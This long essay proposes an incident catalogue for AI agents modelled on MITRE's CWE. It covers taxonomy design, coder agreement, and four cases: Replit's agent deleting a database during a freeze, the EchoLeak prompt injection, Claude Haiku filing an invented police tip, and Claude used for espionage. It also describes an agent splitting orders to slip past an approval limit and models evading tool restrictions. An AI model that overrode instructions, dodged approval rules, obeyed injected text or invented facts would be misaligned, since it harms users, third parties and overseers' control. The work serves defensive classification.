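Placing CWE-1427 under CWE-77 is right for inputs with a fixed form but misleading for free text. A child entry should fit its parent's description, and the parent's main remedies should work on it at least in outline. CWE-564 meets both conditions. CWE-1427 meets the first if "special elements" is interpreted broadly, but it fails the second for any agent that has to read ordinary prose. MITRE could keep the link and add a note about this problem, or move the entry and record an overlap with CWE-77. An agent catalogue should start its own branch and mark the overlap with CWE-1427, so that readers don't assume cleaning input is enough.

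### A branch for agents

Such a branch might look like this, using CWE's names for the levels:

| Level | Entry | Dimension added |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Agent acts on a direction that its user or operator didn't give | Behaviour: acting on a direction |
| Class | Agent treats reading material as an instruction | Resource: material that the agent was only supposed to read |
| Base | Agent treats retrieved text as an instruction | Property: the agent fetched the text itself |
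| Variant | Browsing agent treats hidden text in a web page as an instruction | Technology: web pages, which can contain text that people don't see |

None of the entries requires an attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a checklist for an office move. One line is "cancel the broadband contract", and the agent cancels the contract. The checklist's author was writing for the office manager and meant no harm, but the agent makes the same mistake as the solicitor's agent. The two cases differ in the field that records who wanted the harm.

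Each more specific level should change what somebody can do about the problem. At the base level, the software around the agent can identify the text it fetched, so it can label that text or restrict what the agent may do after reading it. This is harder when a user pastes a letter into a request, because the software may not be able to detect where the user's own words end. At the variant level, another remedy is to give the agent only the text that a person would see on the page, though this wouldn't help with the checklist.

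Arranging entries by level can also suggest related entries that are missing, as it did for Christey. If an agent can mistake retrieved text for an instruction, it can presumably do the same with a tool's description or a message from another agent, and both would be bases in the same class. An agent that obeys a stranger who claims to be the manager belongs under the pillar but not in this class, because the stranger really is giving an order and the remedy is to check who is speaking.

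An analyst would record the solicitor's case under two entries, the base above and "sends private data to someone its user hadn't named", with a link showing that the first led to the second. If nobody knew why the agent had sent the file, the analyst would use only the entry for sending private data.

### Which level suits whom

A developer usually needs a base or a variant, because those entries give specific remedies. Somebody who builds a browser for agents can act on the entry about hidden text right away, but the pillar would give them only the general principle that agents should take instructions from the right people.

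The base is usually the safest choice for an incident analyst. Suppose the solicitor's agent opened four web pages, a PDF and an email before it sent the file, and the firm's log doesn't show which one contained the instruction. The analyst can be sure that the agent retrieved the text, but choosing the variant for web pages would be a guess. Analysts should use the narrowest entry that the evidence supports and move the case to a narrower one if more evidence turns up.

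A regulator is better off using the class. A rule about hidden text in web pages would not cover hidden text in calendar invitations, and the regulator would have to amend it each time agents became able to read a new kind of content. The pillar would be too broad because it also covers impersonation, which calls for identity checks. A rule based on the class might require an operator to get a person's approval before an agent acts on something it has read by sending out personal data.

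The three can still share one set of records. Software can total the cases at every level below the class for the regulator, as long as it counts each case once, even if the analyst gave it two entries in that class. Software can't work out a specific entry from a general one, so analysts should not stop at a general entry merely to save time.

### Signs that the tree is too deep or too shallow

In a tree that is too deep, many entries stay empty. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025) reports that 571 weaknesses appeared in the data for the 2025 Top 25, when CWE had about 940, so some 370 went unused. Those entries may still be useful, because the data covers only published vulnerabilities from a limited period, and an unused entry may help a teacher or someone writing a code checker. But an agent catalogue will have far fewer cases than CVE's tens of thousands a year, and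 at first it could hardly fill a tree of that size.

If two analysts nearly always choose the same class but often choose different bases within it, the division into bases is probably too fine or badly explained. The editors should also look for siblings with identical remedies and for parents with only one child. An only child may mean the parent is unnecessary, although for CWE-118 Christey took it as a reason to look for siblings.

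If a tree is too shallow, some entries cover too many different problems, as CWE-1426 does for unchecked AI output. Analysts who have to use such an entry tend to explain the specific problem in the comments. When the same explanation appears in a dozen cases, that problem should probably get its own entry.

Agent catalogues can do without most variants, because the fields described earlier record where the harmful text came from and what kind of agent read it. With six sources of text and four kinds of agent, one base could have 24 variants, most of them empty. A filter like the one behind CWE's list of bases can produce any of those 24 combinations, so nobody has to write or maintain them. The editors should write a variant only when it has a remedy that its base lacks, as the one for hidden text does.

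## Writing entries that different people apply the same way

A catalogue's totals mean little unless different people would file the same case under the same entry. After 20 years of work on CWE, MITRE admits in its manual for analysts, *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*, that the industry still doesn't match vulnerabilities to entries accurately on a large scale.

### Entries that fit almost anything

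Before MITRE publishes its annual Top 25, its staff check the weakness types that other people have assigned to thousands of vulnerabilities, so they know which entries people misapply. MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022) lists the most problematic ones.

The name of CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor", describes an effect. Analysts choose it when all they know from a report is that an attacker could read private data, but MITRE counts more than 300 weaknesses, including SQL injection, that can have that kind of result. An analyst who filed the MOVEit flaw, a SQL injection, under CWE-200 would have been right about the effect, but a programmer would have learned nothing about the faulty query.

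People often choose CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", because most attacks on software involve some input that the program should have rejected. When MITRE's team examined records that cited it, they found memory errors, injection flaws and other mistakes. People default to CWE-119 for memory errors in the same way, because it covers any program that reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it.

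Sometimes a single word misleads people. CWE-732 is for programs that set the permissions on a file or other resource wrongly, but analysts also use it for programs that never check permissions. People also file reports of "privilege escalation" under CWE-269, "Improper Privilege Management", although escalation is the effect of a weakness rather than a weakness itself. MITRE's team concluded that more than 300 records filed under CWE-269 didn't contain enough information to assign any weakness type.

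Rewriting the entries won't help when a report leaves out too much. Suppose a report states only that a very long input crashes a program. MITRE points out that the program might have written past the end of its memory, tried to allocate far too much memory or failed to handle an error, and each of those has its own CWE number. At least 2,507 CVE records from 2020 and 2021 had too little detail for anyone to identify the weakness. An agent catalogue will receive many reports like "the assistant leaked my files", so it needs a label for "not enough information". Without one, analysts will use the broadest entry.

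### NIST's alternative

*Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024), a NIST proposal that goes beyond better wording, argues that many CWE entries are too broad, overlap with others or leave cause and effect unclear. *Towards a "Periodic Table" of Bugs*, an earlier NIST critique, lists "using input", "intended command" and "correctly neutralizing" as imprecise phrases in one short definition of command injection.

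In *Explainable Vulnerabilities Descriptions with NIST BF*, Bojanova (2022) sorted CWE's memory entries on a grid and found both gaps and overlaps. The grid separates reading from writing, access before the start of a block of memory from access past its end, and one area of memory from another. Editors of an agent catalogue could make a similar grid in an afternoon, with sources of text on one axis and agent actions on the other.

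Analysts using the Bugs Framework describe a weakness by combining a cause, an operation (what the program was doing) and a consequence, rather than picking a ready-made entry. Bojanova writes this as ⟨cause, operation⟩ → consequence. For example, SQL injection is ⟨Missing Code, Sanitize⟩ → SQL Injection, because the program lacks the code that should have made the input safe. Each operation belongs to only one class of weakness, so the classes can't overlap.

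A vulnerability is a chain of these triples, and the consequence of each becomes the cause of the next. Take Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory by sending a short message and claiming that it was long. Bojanova's main chain is roughly this:

| Cause | Operation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code | Verify the claimed length | A length that doesn't match the message |
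| Wrong size | Move to a new position in memory | A position past the end of the message |
| Position past the end | Read | The server reads, and sends back, other data |

The CVE record gives the faulty read as the root cause. NVD assigned CWE-125, which also covers reads before the start of the memory. In Bojanova's chain, the root cause is the missing check. Adding that check removes the vulnerability, while a fix later in the chain only mitigates it.

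The triples also expose duplicates, since many CWE entries turn out to have the same triple.

Finding the root cause doesn't always lead to a more useful CWE number. NVD filed CVE-2018-5907 under CWE-190, which covers calculations whose result is too large for the space reserved for it. The program had failed to check a number before the calculation, and it misused memory afterwards. Bojanova identifies the root cause as CWE-20, and she is probably right about the flaw, but MITRE discourages people from using that entry. A triple is more informative because it separates the missing check from what went wrong next.

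Two analysts can write different descriptions of the same risk even when a strict grammar ensures that everyone reads each description the same way. If they agree on each of a description's three parts 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The method also relies on program code. Bojanova's tools can generate the possible chains behind a vulnerability, but somebody has to compare them with the code and its fix to find the right one. There is no such code for the purchasing agent that split a £900 order. The framework is also unfinished, and *BF Expressive Power* describes what it will be able to do "once fully developed".

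An agent catalogue can require every entry to name an operation and a consequence, while accepting "unknown" as the cause. Suppose one editor drafts "agent overshares" and another drafts "agent leaks client data". If both entries name the operation as "sends a message" and the consequence as "private data reaches someone the agent's user hadn't named", the catalogue needs only one of them.

### MITRE's labels and repairs

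MITRE has kept its prose entries and added warnings to them. Every CWE entry has a label that marks its use for classifying real vulnerabilities as allowed, allowed after careful review, discouraged or prohibited. Notes below the label give the reason and often suggest alternatives.

One example is GCVE's *Improper Access Control*, a copy of CWE-284 as it stood in April 2026. The entry is a pillar, and MITRE labels it "Discouraged" because people often misuse or misinterpret it and could usually be more specific. Some of the misuse comes from analysts carrying over the heading "Broken Access Control" from OWASP's Top Ten for web applications. MITRE also doubts that the security community will ever agree on what "access control" and "authorization" mean.

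The notes suggest seven replacements for CWE-284, including missing authentication, weak authentication and missing authorization. Some of these also need care. MITRE's *CWE-862*, on missing authorization, may be used only after careful review, and people often misread another of the suggestions, the permissions entry CWE-732.

MITRE also teaches analysts to distinguish the mistake from the conditions and effects of an attack. "Missing authentication" describes a mistake, "unauthenticated remote attacker" describes who can exploit it, and "gain privileges" describes what the attacker gets. Only "missing authentication" helps an analyst choose a CWE entry. Reports about agents need the same distinction. "A malicious email gave an attacker the client's files" describes a condition and an effect but omits what the agent did, which an analyst needs to know to choose an entry from a list of behaviours.

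Analysts seem to be paying some attention to the labels. MITRE counted 2,017 mappings to discouraged entries in the 2024 Top 25, or 10.2% of the total. In 2025 it counted 1,535, or 5.4%, although the total had grown by more than 40%. MITRE changed its calculation method between the two years, but it reports that the old method would also have shown a fall.

Part of the improvement probably comes from MITRE's data cleaning. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), one organisation that publishes many records often listed a broad entry next to the correct narrow one. MITRE deleted the broad entries before counting.

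The share of mappings to discouraged entries had risen the year before, from 9.3% to 10.2%. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) gives a likely reason. In earlier years MITRE's staff had concentrated on correcting misused entries, but in 2024 they left most of the checking to the CNAs, which reviewed only 27% of the data. Labels alone may therefore do little to prevent misuse. CWE-284, a discouraged entry, even entered the Top 25 for the first time in 2025, at number 19 (SecurityWeek, 2025). Its 508 mappings were a third of all mappings to discouraged entries on the list.

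CWE Root Cause Mapping Benchmark's *Top25 2022, 2023 EDA* counts 242 distinct labels in the records for those two lists before MITRE's team rechecked them, and 481 after. The team still marked 7.4% of the mappings as lacking information and another 5.1% as "unsure". If experts with time to investigate can't decide in one case out of eight, the people maintaining an agent catalogue shouldn't expect to assign every report an entry number.

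### How often experts differ

In 2025 MITRE's team picked out 9,468 of 39,080 CVE records for rechecking because their weakness types were too broad, were often misused, or didn't match keywords in the description. The team sent the records, with suggestions from a language model, to the 281 CNAs that had published them, and received answers on 2,459. These answers could have given a good estimate of how often experts disagree about a weakness type, but the published total doesn't separate corrections from confirmations.

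Better figures exist for severity scores, which many of the same organisations assign to the same records. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared 44,180 records that both NVD and a CNA had scored. Each score combines eight judgements. For 194 of the 266 CNAs (73%), at least half of the scores differed from NVD's on one or more judgements.

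Ratings can also vary within a single organisation. Zhang and colleagues found Microsoft records with identical descriptions but ratings that ranged from medium to critical. When they asked NVD and several CNAs about such differences, they learned that some were human errors, but in other cases the organisations had good reason to differ.

Weakness types may be more or less inconsistent than severity scores. An analyst has only a handful of options for each part of a severity score but more than 900 weakness types to choose from, which should make agreement on types harder. But the type of mistake may be obvious from the code, while severity requires a guess about what an attacker could achieve.

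### OpenClaw in CWE's terms

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their files, messages and online accounts. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) used CWE to classify the security problems that OpenClaw's users and developers reported. Two language models reduced more than 25,000 Reddit posts to 1,218 candidates, and people then picked out the 162 that described a real security concern. They also kept 180 of 358 GitHub issues that carried a security label.

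The 342 reports yielded 521 mappings to 59 types of weakness. Akhond and colleagues sorted the types into eight groups, of which these were the largest:

| Group | Mappings | Share | Most frequent type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | CWE-284, Improper Access Control |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | CWE-200, Exposure of Sensitive Information |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | CWE-20, Improper Input Validation |

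The three most frequent types are all on MITRE's 2022 list of troublesome entries. CWE-284 is labelled "Discouraged", and so is CWE-20, according to a copy of MITRE's data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models.

Akhond and colleagues used broad types because Reddit users seldom explain which part of a program failed. The coders kept a general entry when a post gave no details, and chose narrower ones for GitHub issues when they could. This is better than guessing, but it limits what a developer can learn from the totals. A developer can see that many people worry about what OpenClaw can reach, because "Access" is the largest group, but still wouldn't know whether to add a password, correct a faulty check or reduce the agent's permissions.

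At least one example may fit a narrower type than the one the coders chose. A Reddit user described an OpenClaw gateway that was open without any access management, and the coders chose CWE-284. If anyone could connect without proving who they were, missing authentication (CWE-306) would fit, and MITRE suggests it as one replacement for CWE-284.

A narrower CWE entry wouldn't help with other complaints. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and found that it was sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Akhond and colleagues use this complaint to illustrate the access group. A permission check may have failed, or the agent may have had every permission it needed and sent messages that nobody had asked for. The second explanation would make it misbehaviour, which would need a different remedy. An entry such as "sends messages its user didn't request" fits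 both explanations.

Two people checked each item separately and agreed exactly on 154 of the 162 posts and 175 of the 180 issues. This agreement is very high, but the task was largely to decide whether a report described a real security concern. Akhond and colleagues do not report separately how often two people chose the same CWE type, which is a much harder decision.

### Agreement beyond chance

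Suppose the editors of an agent catalogue draft an entry called "Agent gets round an approval rule", with no further explanation. They give 100 reports to two coders, who decide separately whether each report fits. The results of this invented test are:

| | Coder B: fits | Coder B: doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: fits** | 30 | 15 |
| **Coder A: doesn't fit** | 15 | 40 |

They agree on 70 reports, which sounds respectable. But each coder accepted 45 reports and rejected 55. If they had done so at random, they would both have accepted about 20% of the reports (0.45 × 0.45) and both rejected about 30% (0.55 × 0.55). They would therefore have agreed on 50.5% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

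κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

Many researchers call agreement "substantial" from 0.61 upwards, so this entry isn't ready.

### What coders achieve on agent failures

Other researchers often reuse MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts 14 types of failure in teams of agents that work on one task into three groups. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the groups as system design (for example, an agent doesn't keep to its role), misalignment between agents (one ignores what another told it) and task verification (nobody checks the result properly).

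Cemri and colleagues had a language model apply the labels and compared its choices with experts' choices. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the model was right 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. *Ask Your Advisor* then applied the same 14 types to failures of other agent systems and reports 87.5% agreement on the main label. This result is encouraging, but the paper reuses MAST more than it replicates it, and a plain percentage can't be compared with a kappa.

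People can agree on how to apply MAST's 14 types even if those types leave out many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares MAST with a taxonomy of 65 types, built partly from failures that developers had reported on GitHub. Of those failures, 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The researchers also checked 50 failures one by one and judged that 39 fit no MAST type, more than the 33 that the comparison of types had suggested.

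The two methods gave the same answer for 36 of the 50 failures. Kappa was only about 0.32, so it is hard to agree even on whether an existing taxonomy covers a case. MAST was designed for agents that work together, so many of the GitHub failures may have been outside its scope.

A type can also change its meaning in a new setting. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that when agents work for different people, the same act can be loyal to one person and a failure for another. A buyer's agent that conceals the buyer's top price from the seller's agent is doing its job, but an agent that conceals the same figure from a colleague on its own team probably isn't. An entry's definition should therefore specify whose intent the agent acted against.

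Agreement varies a lot between entries in the same taxonomy. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. All three chose exactly the same categories for 52% of the cases, and kappa, in a version for more than two coders, was 0.57. It was only 0.37 for failures where the agents repeated themselves or stopped making progress. A third attempt at the same step could be a failure or sensible persistence, so the team wrote an explicit rule for that category.

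The same coders found it easier to locate a failure than to name it. In 74% of cases, all three picked the same step as the point where things went wrong.

Visible behaviour may be easier to label consistently than hidden influences. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports how closely two experts agreed when labelling different types of failure in groups of AI agents that discuss patients. Across 330 cases, their kappa was 0.88 for discussions in which a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority view, which a reader can see in the transcript. It was 0.65 for reasoning "distorted by authority bias", for which the reader has to infer why an agent changed its mind. Two entries are too few to establish a general pattern, and some less visible failures in the same study also had high agreement.

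There is also some direct evidence that the categories themselves matter. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) had the same panel of language models, with the same instructions, label the same agent failures using two sets of categories. Agreement with experts was 0.52 with 20 categories written by people and 0.68 with 29 categories derived from examples of failures. Agreement was scored on only three broad areas, so this doesn't show that the models distinguished all 29 categories well.

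### Rewriting an entry

The coders who disagreed about 30 of the 100 reports now explain their choices. It turns out that "gets round" was the main problem. One coder accepted only reports in which the agent seemed to be avoiding the rule on purpose, and the other accepted any report in which the rule failed to catch something. They also disagreed about agents that had simply not asked for approval. The editors rewrite the entry so that nobody has to guess what the agent was trying to do:

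| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | The agent achieves a result that needs a person's approval by taking steps that the approval rule doesn't catch, and nobody approves the result. |
| Include if all are true | The rule was in force. The steps together produced a result that the rule was meant to cover. Nobody with authority approved it. |
| Exclude if either is true | A person told the agent to take those steps. The steps answered separate requests. |
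| Nearest confusable entry | "Acts without required approval": the agent takes an action that the rule does catch, and doesn't wait for an answer. |
| Clear example | The agent replaces a £900 order with two of £450, below the £500 limit. |
| Difficult example | The supplier accepts no order above £500, so the agent places two. This fits, because the firm still spent £900 without approval. The supplier's limit goes in the field for the suspected cause. |
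| Counterexample | A user asks for £450 of paper on Monday and £450 of chairs on Thursday. |

The counterexample and the difficult example are probably more useful than the clear one, since nobody doubts how to classify the clear one. When two entries are easy to confuse, each should explain how it differs from the other, so that analysts get the same advice whichever entry they open first.

Two coders who didn't write the entry then test it on 100 new reports, because coders who had seen the old ones might remember the discussion. The reports should include many near misses. The coders work separately and don't see existing labels, unlike the second person who checked the Agent Incident Registry. This time they both accept 42 reports and both reject 48, and each accepts five that the other rejects.

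They agree on 90 reports. Each has accepted 47 and rejected 53, so chance agreement is 0.47 × 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.53, or about 0.502. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.80.

The editors have to calculate agreement before the coders discuss their answers. *AgentAsk* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.84 for labels on 824 agent logs, but the annotators went through several rounds of checking each other's work and settling differences. If kappa was calculated after those rounds, it shows how well people can reach a compromise, and a new analyst working alone might do much worse. MITRE's advice to show a mapping to a colleague with different skills is sensible for everyday work, but that review doesn't measure agreement either, because the colleague already knows the proposed answer.

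Double coding takes a lot of work, so a small team can't do it for every report. It could test each new entry once, test it again after any change to its meaning, and double-code a small random sample of ordinary reports each year to check whether people still apply the entries the same way. The team could also easily copy MITRE's four labels. An entry with a kappa of 0.39 could stay in the catalogue as "Discouraged" until somebody improves it.

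### What a high kappa can hide

Coders can agree closely on how to apply an entry that is too broad to be of much use, such as "the agent did something its user didn't want". CWE-284 may well have this problem. The editors should therefore also ask a few developers and operators what they would do differently after reading an entry.

Coders can also agree and be wrong. Suppose a developer announces that its agent invented a patient's chest pain because training had rewarded quick appointments. If two coders read the announcement and record that cause, their agreement shows only that they read the same announcement. Language models used as coders may share mistakes in the same way, especially if they are copies of one model. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* tested this by replacing a mixed panel with four copies of GPT-5.4. Agreement with the experts fell from 0.68 to 0.63,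 although the difference disappeared when more of the panel had to agree on a label.

When a failure is rare, kappa can be low even if the coders agree on almost every report. Suppose that out of 100 reports, two coders both accept two, both reject 94, and each accept two that the other rejects. They agree 96% of the time, but kappa is only 0.48, because it corrects for chance agreement, and two people who reject nearly every report would usually agree by chance. Most entries in a new catalogue will describe rare failures, so the editors should publish the four counts along with kappa and test each entry on a set that includes enough reports likely to match it.

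The editors can also publish the test reports, after removing private details. The CWE Root Cause Mapping Benchmark project planned a similar public set of vulnerability records, labelled with weakness types known to be correct, so that people could compare their tools. New analysts could practise on the editors' set before they handle real reports. The set should include the ten reports on which the coders still disagreed, with both answers and the reasons for each.

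## Testing a draft catalogue on four public cases

The purchasing agent and the clinic agent are invented, so they unsurprisingly fit the proposed design, but real cases are messier. Four well-known cases make a fair test because they differ in who wanted the harm and in whether any harm occurred. Except where a source is named, the classifications are the author's illustrations, and another editor could reasonably choose differently.

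### What happened

In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a production database, the one a working product depends on. It did so during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions not to make any, according to Kumar and colleagues' summary of the reports. The user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, wrote online that the agent told him the data couldn't be restored. He tried to restore it anyway and succeeded.

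In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, send a company's data to an outsider. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The victim didn't have to click on anything, but Copilot had to retrieve the email while the victim was using it. Nobody has documented harm to a customer.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia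 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the website gave no description. The tip was marked as spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did most of the work. The operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

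### What the existing lists can name

Only EchoLeak has a CVE number. Some of the organisations that the spies broke into may have had software flaws with CVE numbers, but those numbers would refer only to flaws in the victims' software, not to Claude's part in the spying.

CWE fits the Replit case better than one might expect. Missing authorization (CWE-862) applies if the platform let the agent run a destructive command without checking whether a freeze was in force. Unnecessary privileges (CWE-250) applies if the agent didn't need to be able to delete live data. Both are useful to Replit's engineers, who could add a check or remove a permission. But neither entry captures that the agent made changes after being told not to. The same failure could happen when a user tells an agent not to email a client before Friday, and a check on database commands wouldn't prevent it.

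CWE-1427, prompt injection, is the most natural entry for EchoLeak, though the existing doubts about that entry and third-party text still apply. The best available entry for the false tip is CWE-1426, which covers unchecked AI output. An analyst could defend CWE-1426 for all four real cases, so it is as uninformative here as it was for the invented ones.

CAPEC's newest version predates all four cases. Its broad pattern for command injection is the nearest match for EchoLeak, if we accept MITRE's view that prompt injection is a kind of command injection. ATLAS is more precise because it lists techniques for prompt injection and for getting data out through an agent's own tools. Neither list covers Replit or the false tip, because no adversary took part in either case.

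Although the espionage campaign involved many adversaries, ATLAS covers only a small part of it. It includes the trick the operators used to get Claude to cooperate, but not what Claude then did to other people's computers. MITRE's ATT&CK, an older list of what intruders do in ordinary networks, covers the break-ins but doesn't distinguish those carried out by a team of people from those carried out by one person with an agent.

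OWASP's agentic list has a heading for every case, at least under Kumar and colleagues' decision rules. EchoLeak is a goal hijack, because an attacker's content redirected the agent. Replit falls under "tool misuse and exploitation", which by their rule covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges. The rule doesn't require that anyone tricked the agent, so it is wider than Tenable's one-line description of the heading. The false tip fits there too, since the model could submit forms and nobody had forbidden it.

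The espionage campaign goes under "rogue agents", which is misleading in this case. The rule covers agents that behave harmfully or deceptively outside their intended function or authorised scope, and it expressly includes agents that an adversary operates. Replit's agent could also qualify, because it acted during a freeze. The category can therefore include both an agent that defied its user and one that did what its users wanted. A manager who saw a rise in "rogue agents" wouldn't know whether to restrain the agents or investigate the customers.

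| Case | CVE | CWE | CAPEC or ATLAS | OWASP's agentic list | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | None | CWE-862 or CWE-250 | None | Tool misuse, perhaps rogue agents | The agent acted against an explicit instruction |
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | CWE-1427 | Prompt injection in ATLAS, command injection in CAPEC | Goal hijack | Nobody is known to have suffered from it |
| False tip | None | CWE-1426, a weak match | None | Tool misuse, perhaps rogue agents | The agent invented a fact, and the police were the recipient |
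| Espionage | None for Claude's part | CWE-1426, a weak match | The deception of Claude, in ATLAS | Rogue agents | The people operating the agent wanted the harm |

### Filing the cases by behaviour

Under the design proposed here, an editor would file each case by what the agent did. Three of the four are easy to file. Replit's agent belongs under "takes an action that its user has forbidden". EchoLeak needs the same two linked entries as the solicitor's case, one for treating retrieved text as an instruction and one for sending out private data. The false tip fits "gives invented information to a third party as fact", as does the case of the fictional agent that told a clinic its patient had chest pain. Those two agents probably gave false information for different reasons, which an editor can note under the suspected cause.

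Anthropic also groups its findings by behaviour. The false tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
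- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

With a little tightening, these could go straight into a catalogue. "Sensitive" would need a definition, for one thing.

The espionage campaign is harder to catalogue, and it exposes a weakness in listing behaviours. Nobody could recognise the behaviour "carries out a cyberattack" from the agent's log alone, because a company that hires a security tester wants an agent to do much the same things. The spy and the tester differ in whether the system's owner agreed, so a better entry is "enters a computer system without its owner's permission".

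That wording also covers incidents in which no one meant any harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude behaved as it did in the espionage campaign, and in both cases it had been given a false account of its situation, deliberately by the spies and mistakenly by the testers.

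I think this is a strength of the design. A list of attacks would leave out the test incidents, and a list of accidents would leave out the campaign, but someone working on how an agent could verify that it has permission needs both. Anyone counting misuse can still separate them using the field that records who wanted the harm.

The case requires one change, though. Under the definition used so far, an agent misbehaves when it acts against its user or operator. The spies were Claude's users and did not object to what it did. The record must therefore also include what the affected party had agreed to, even if that party never used the agent.

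### The minimum record

Each gap in the table points to a fact that the record should include. Eight fields seem to be enough: what triggered the event, the authority granted, the action taken, the state of the safeguards, the versions of the model and its scaffold, the grade of the evidence, the harm, and links to types. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and controls what input it receives.

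**Trigger.** An editor should distinguish what triggered the agent from who wanted the harm. In EchoLeak, an outsider wrote the email, but a user's ordinary Copilot session triggered the leak. In Philadelphia, the trigger was a test that happened to select a police web page.

**Authority.** A single label for autonomy leaves out too much here. Kumar and colleagues class EchoLeak as the work of an "assistant" and Replit as "semi-autonomous". They chose the second label because Replit's agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each, though within a task its user had delegated. They sensibly base these labels on the authority the agent exercised in the event rather than on the product's marketing.

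Even that doesn't capture the difference between Replit and Philadelphia. Replit's agent disobeyed an order not to make changes. Haiku was told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. A developer who sees only "exceeded its authority" in both records will look for disobedience in Haiku, when the problem was incomplete instructions. The record should list what was permitted and forbidden, and note when the instructions didn't cover the agent's action.

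**Action.** The record must describe what the action meant. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the log of a web-browsing agent may show only that the agent clicked on a region of a page, when an investigator needs to know that it clicked "approve". A similar log of the Philadelphia case would show some typing and a click, which a reader could mistake for a newsletter sign-up.

**Safeguards.** An editor needs to know whether each safeguard existed, was on, and worked. In Anthropic's four security-test incidents, the models ran without the cyber safeguards built into the company's released models, as is standard in such tests. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of what a customer's copy would do, though they are evidence of what the models may do without those safeguards. Kumar and colleagues have a good rule for sources that don't mention a safeguard, which is to record "unknown"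 and never infer that there was none.

A model's name isn't always enough to identify what was involved in an incident. One of the four test incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which may behave differently from the one customers got. The scaffold matters as much as the version, because a tool that asks for confirmation before it submits a form might have stopped the false tip without any change to Haiku.

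The evidence grade should apply to each field, since one record can mix well-established facts with guesses. Anthropic confirmed the Philadelphia submission from its own logs, and police then found the tip in the website's records, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Only Anthropic has explained why Haiku submitted the tip. The espionage case relies much more heavily on Anthropic's account, because the company didn't name the organisations that the spies attacked, so outsiders can't easily ask them.

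A simple scale would do: A for a fact that two parties confirm from separate records, B for one party's account of its own records, and C for second-hand reports.

**Harm.** Realised and potential harm need separate fields, and neither should depend on how the case came to light. The title of a paper on EchoLeak calls it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues recorded it as demonstrated only. Research demonstrations can still cause harm. In one from their registry, attacker-controlled code ran on the computers of 16 people who hadn't consented.

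The record should include potential harm because the law may not require anyone to report it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's duty to report serious AI incidents depends on harm, not on whether an agent was compromised. EchoLeak therefore falls outside that duty unless it causes such harm.

**Links** connect the record to behaviour entries, a suspected cause, a missing control and any matching entries in other lists. An editor should mark weak matches, such as CWE-1426 in the false tip case, or a program will give them the same weight as stronger ones, such as CWE-1427 in EchoLeak.

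### One complete record

The false tip makes the best specimen because it has no CVE number and two organisations have described it. The catalogue numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number and title | 20031, Model sends police an invented murder tip | Editor |
| Event | 18 July 2026, 11:27 p.m. in Philadelphia | A for the date, B for the time |
| Discovery and notice | Anthropic found it on 28 September. It told police on 7 October by their account, 8 October by its own. It published the case on 9 October. | B |
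| Trigger | A test in which the model made up and performed tasks on randomly selected web pages | B |
| Who wanted the harm | Nobody, as far as Anthropic can tell | B |
| Authority granted | Permitted: performing tasks on live web pages. Forbidden: logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases, submitting anything destructive. Silent: other forms. | B |
| What the affected party had agreed to | Nothing. Police didn't know of the test. | B |
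| Action | Submitted a murder tip | A |
| Content of the tip | Claimed to have seen someone matching a description that the website didn't give. Name and contact fields left empty. | B |
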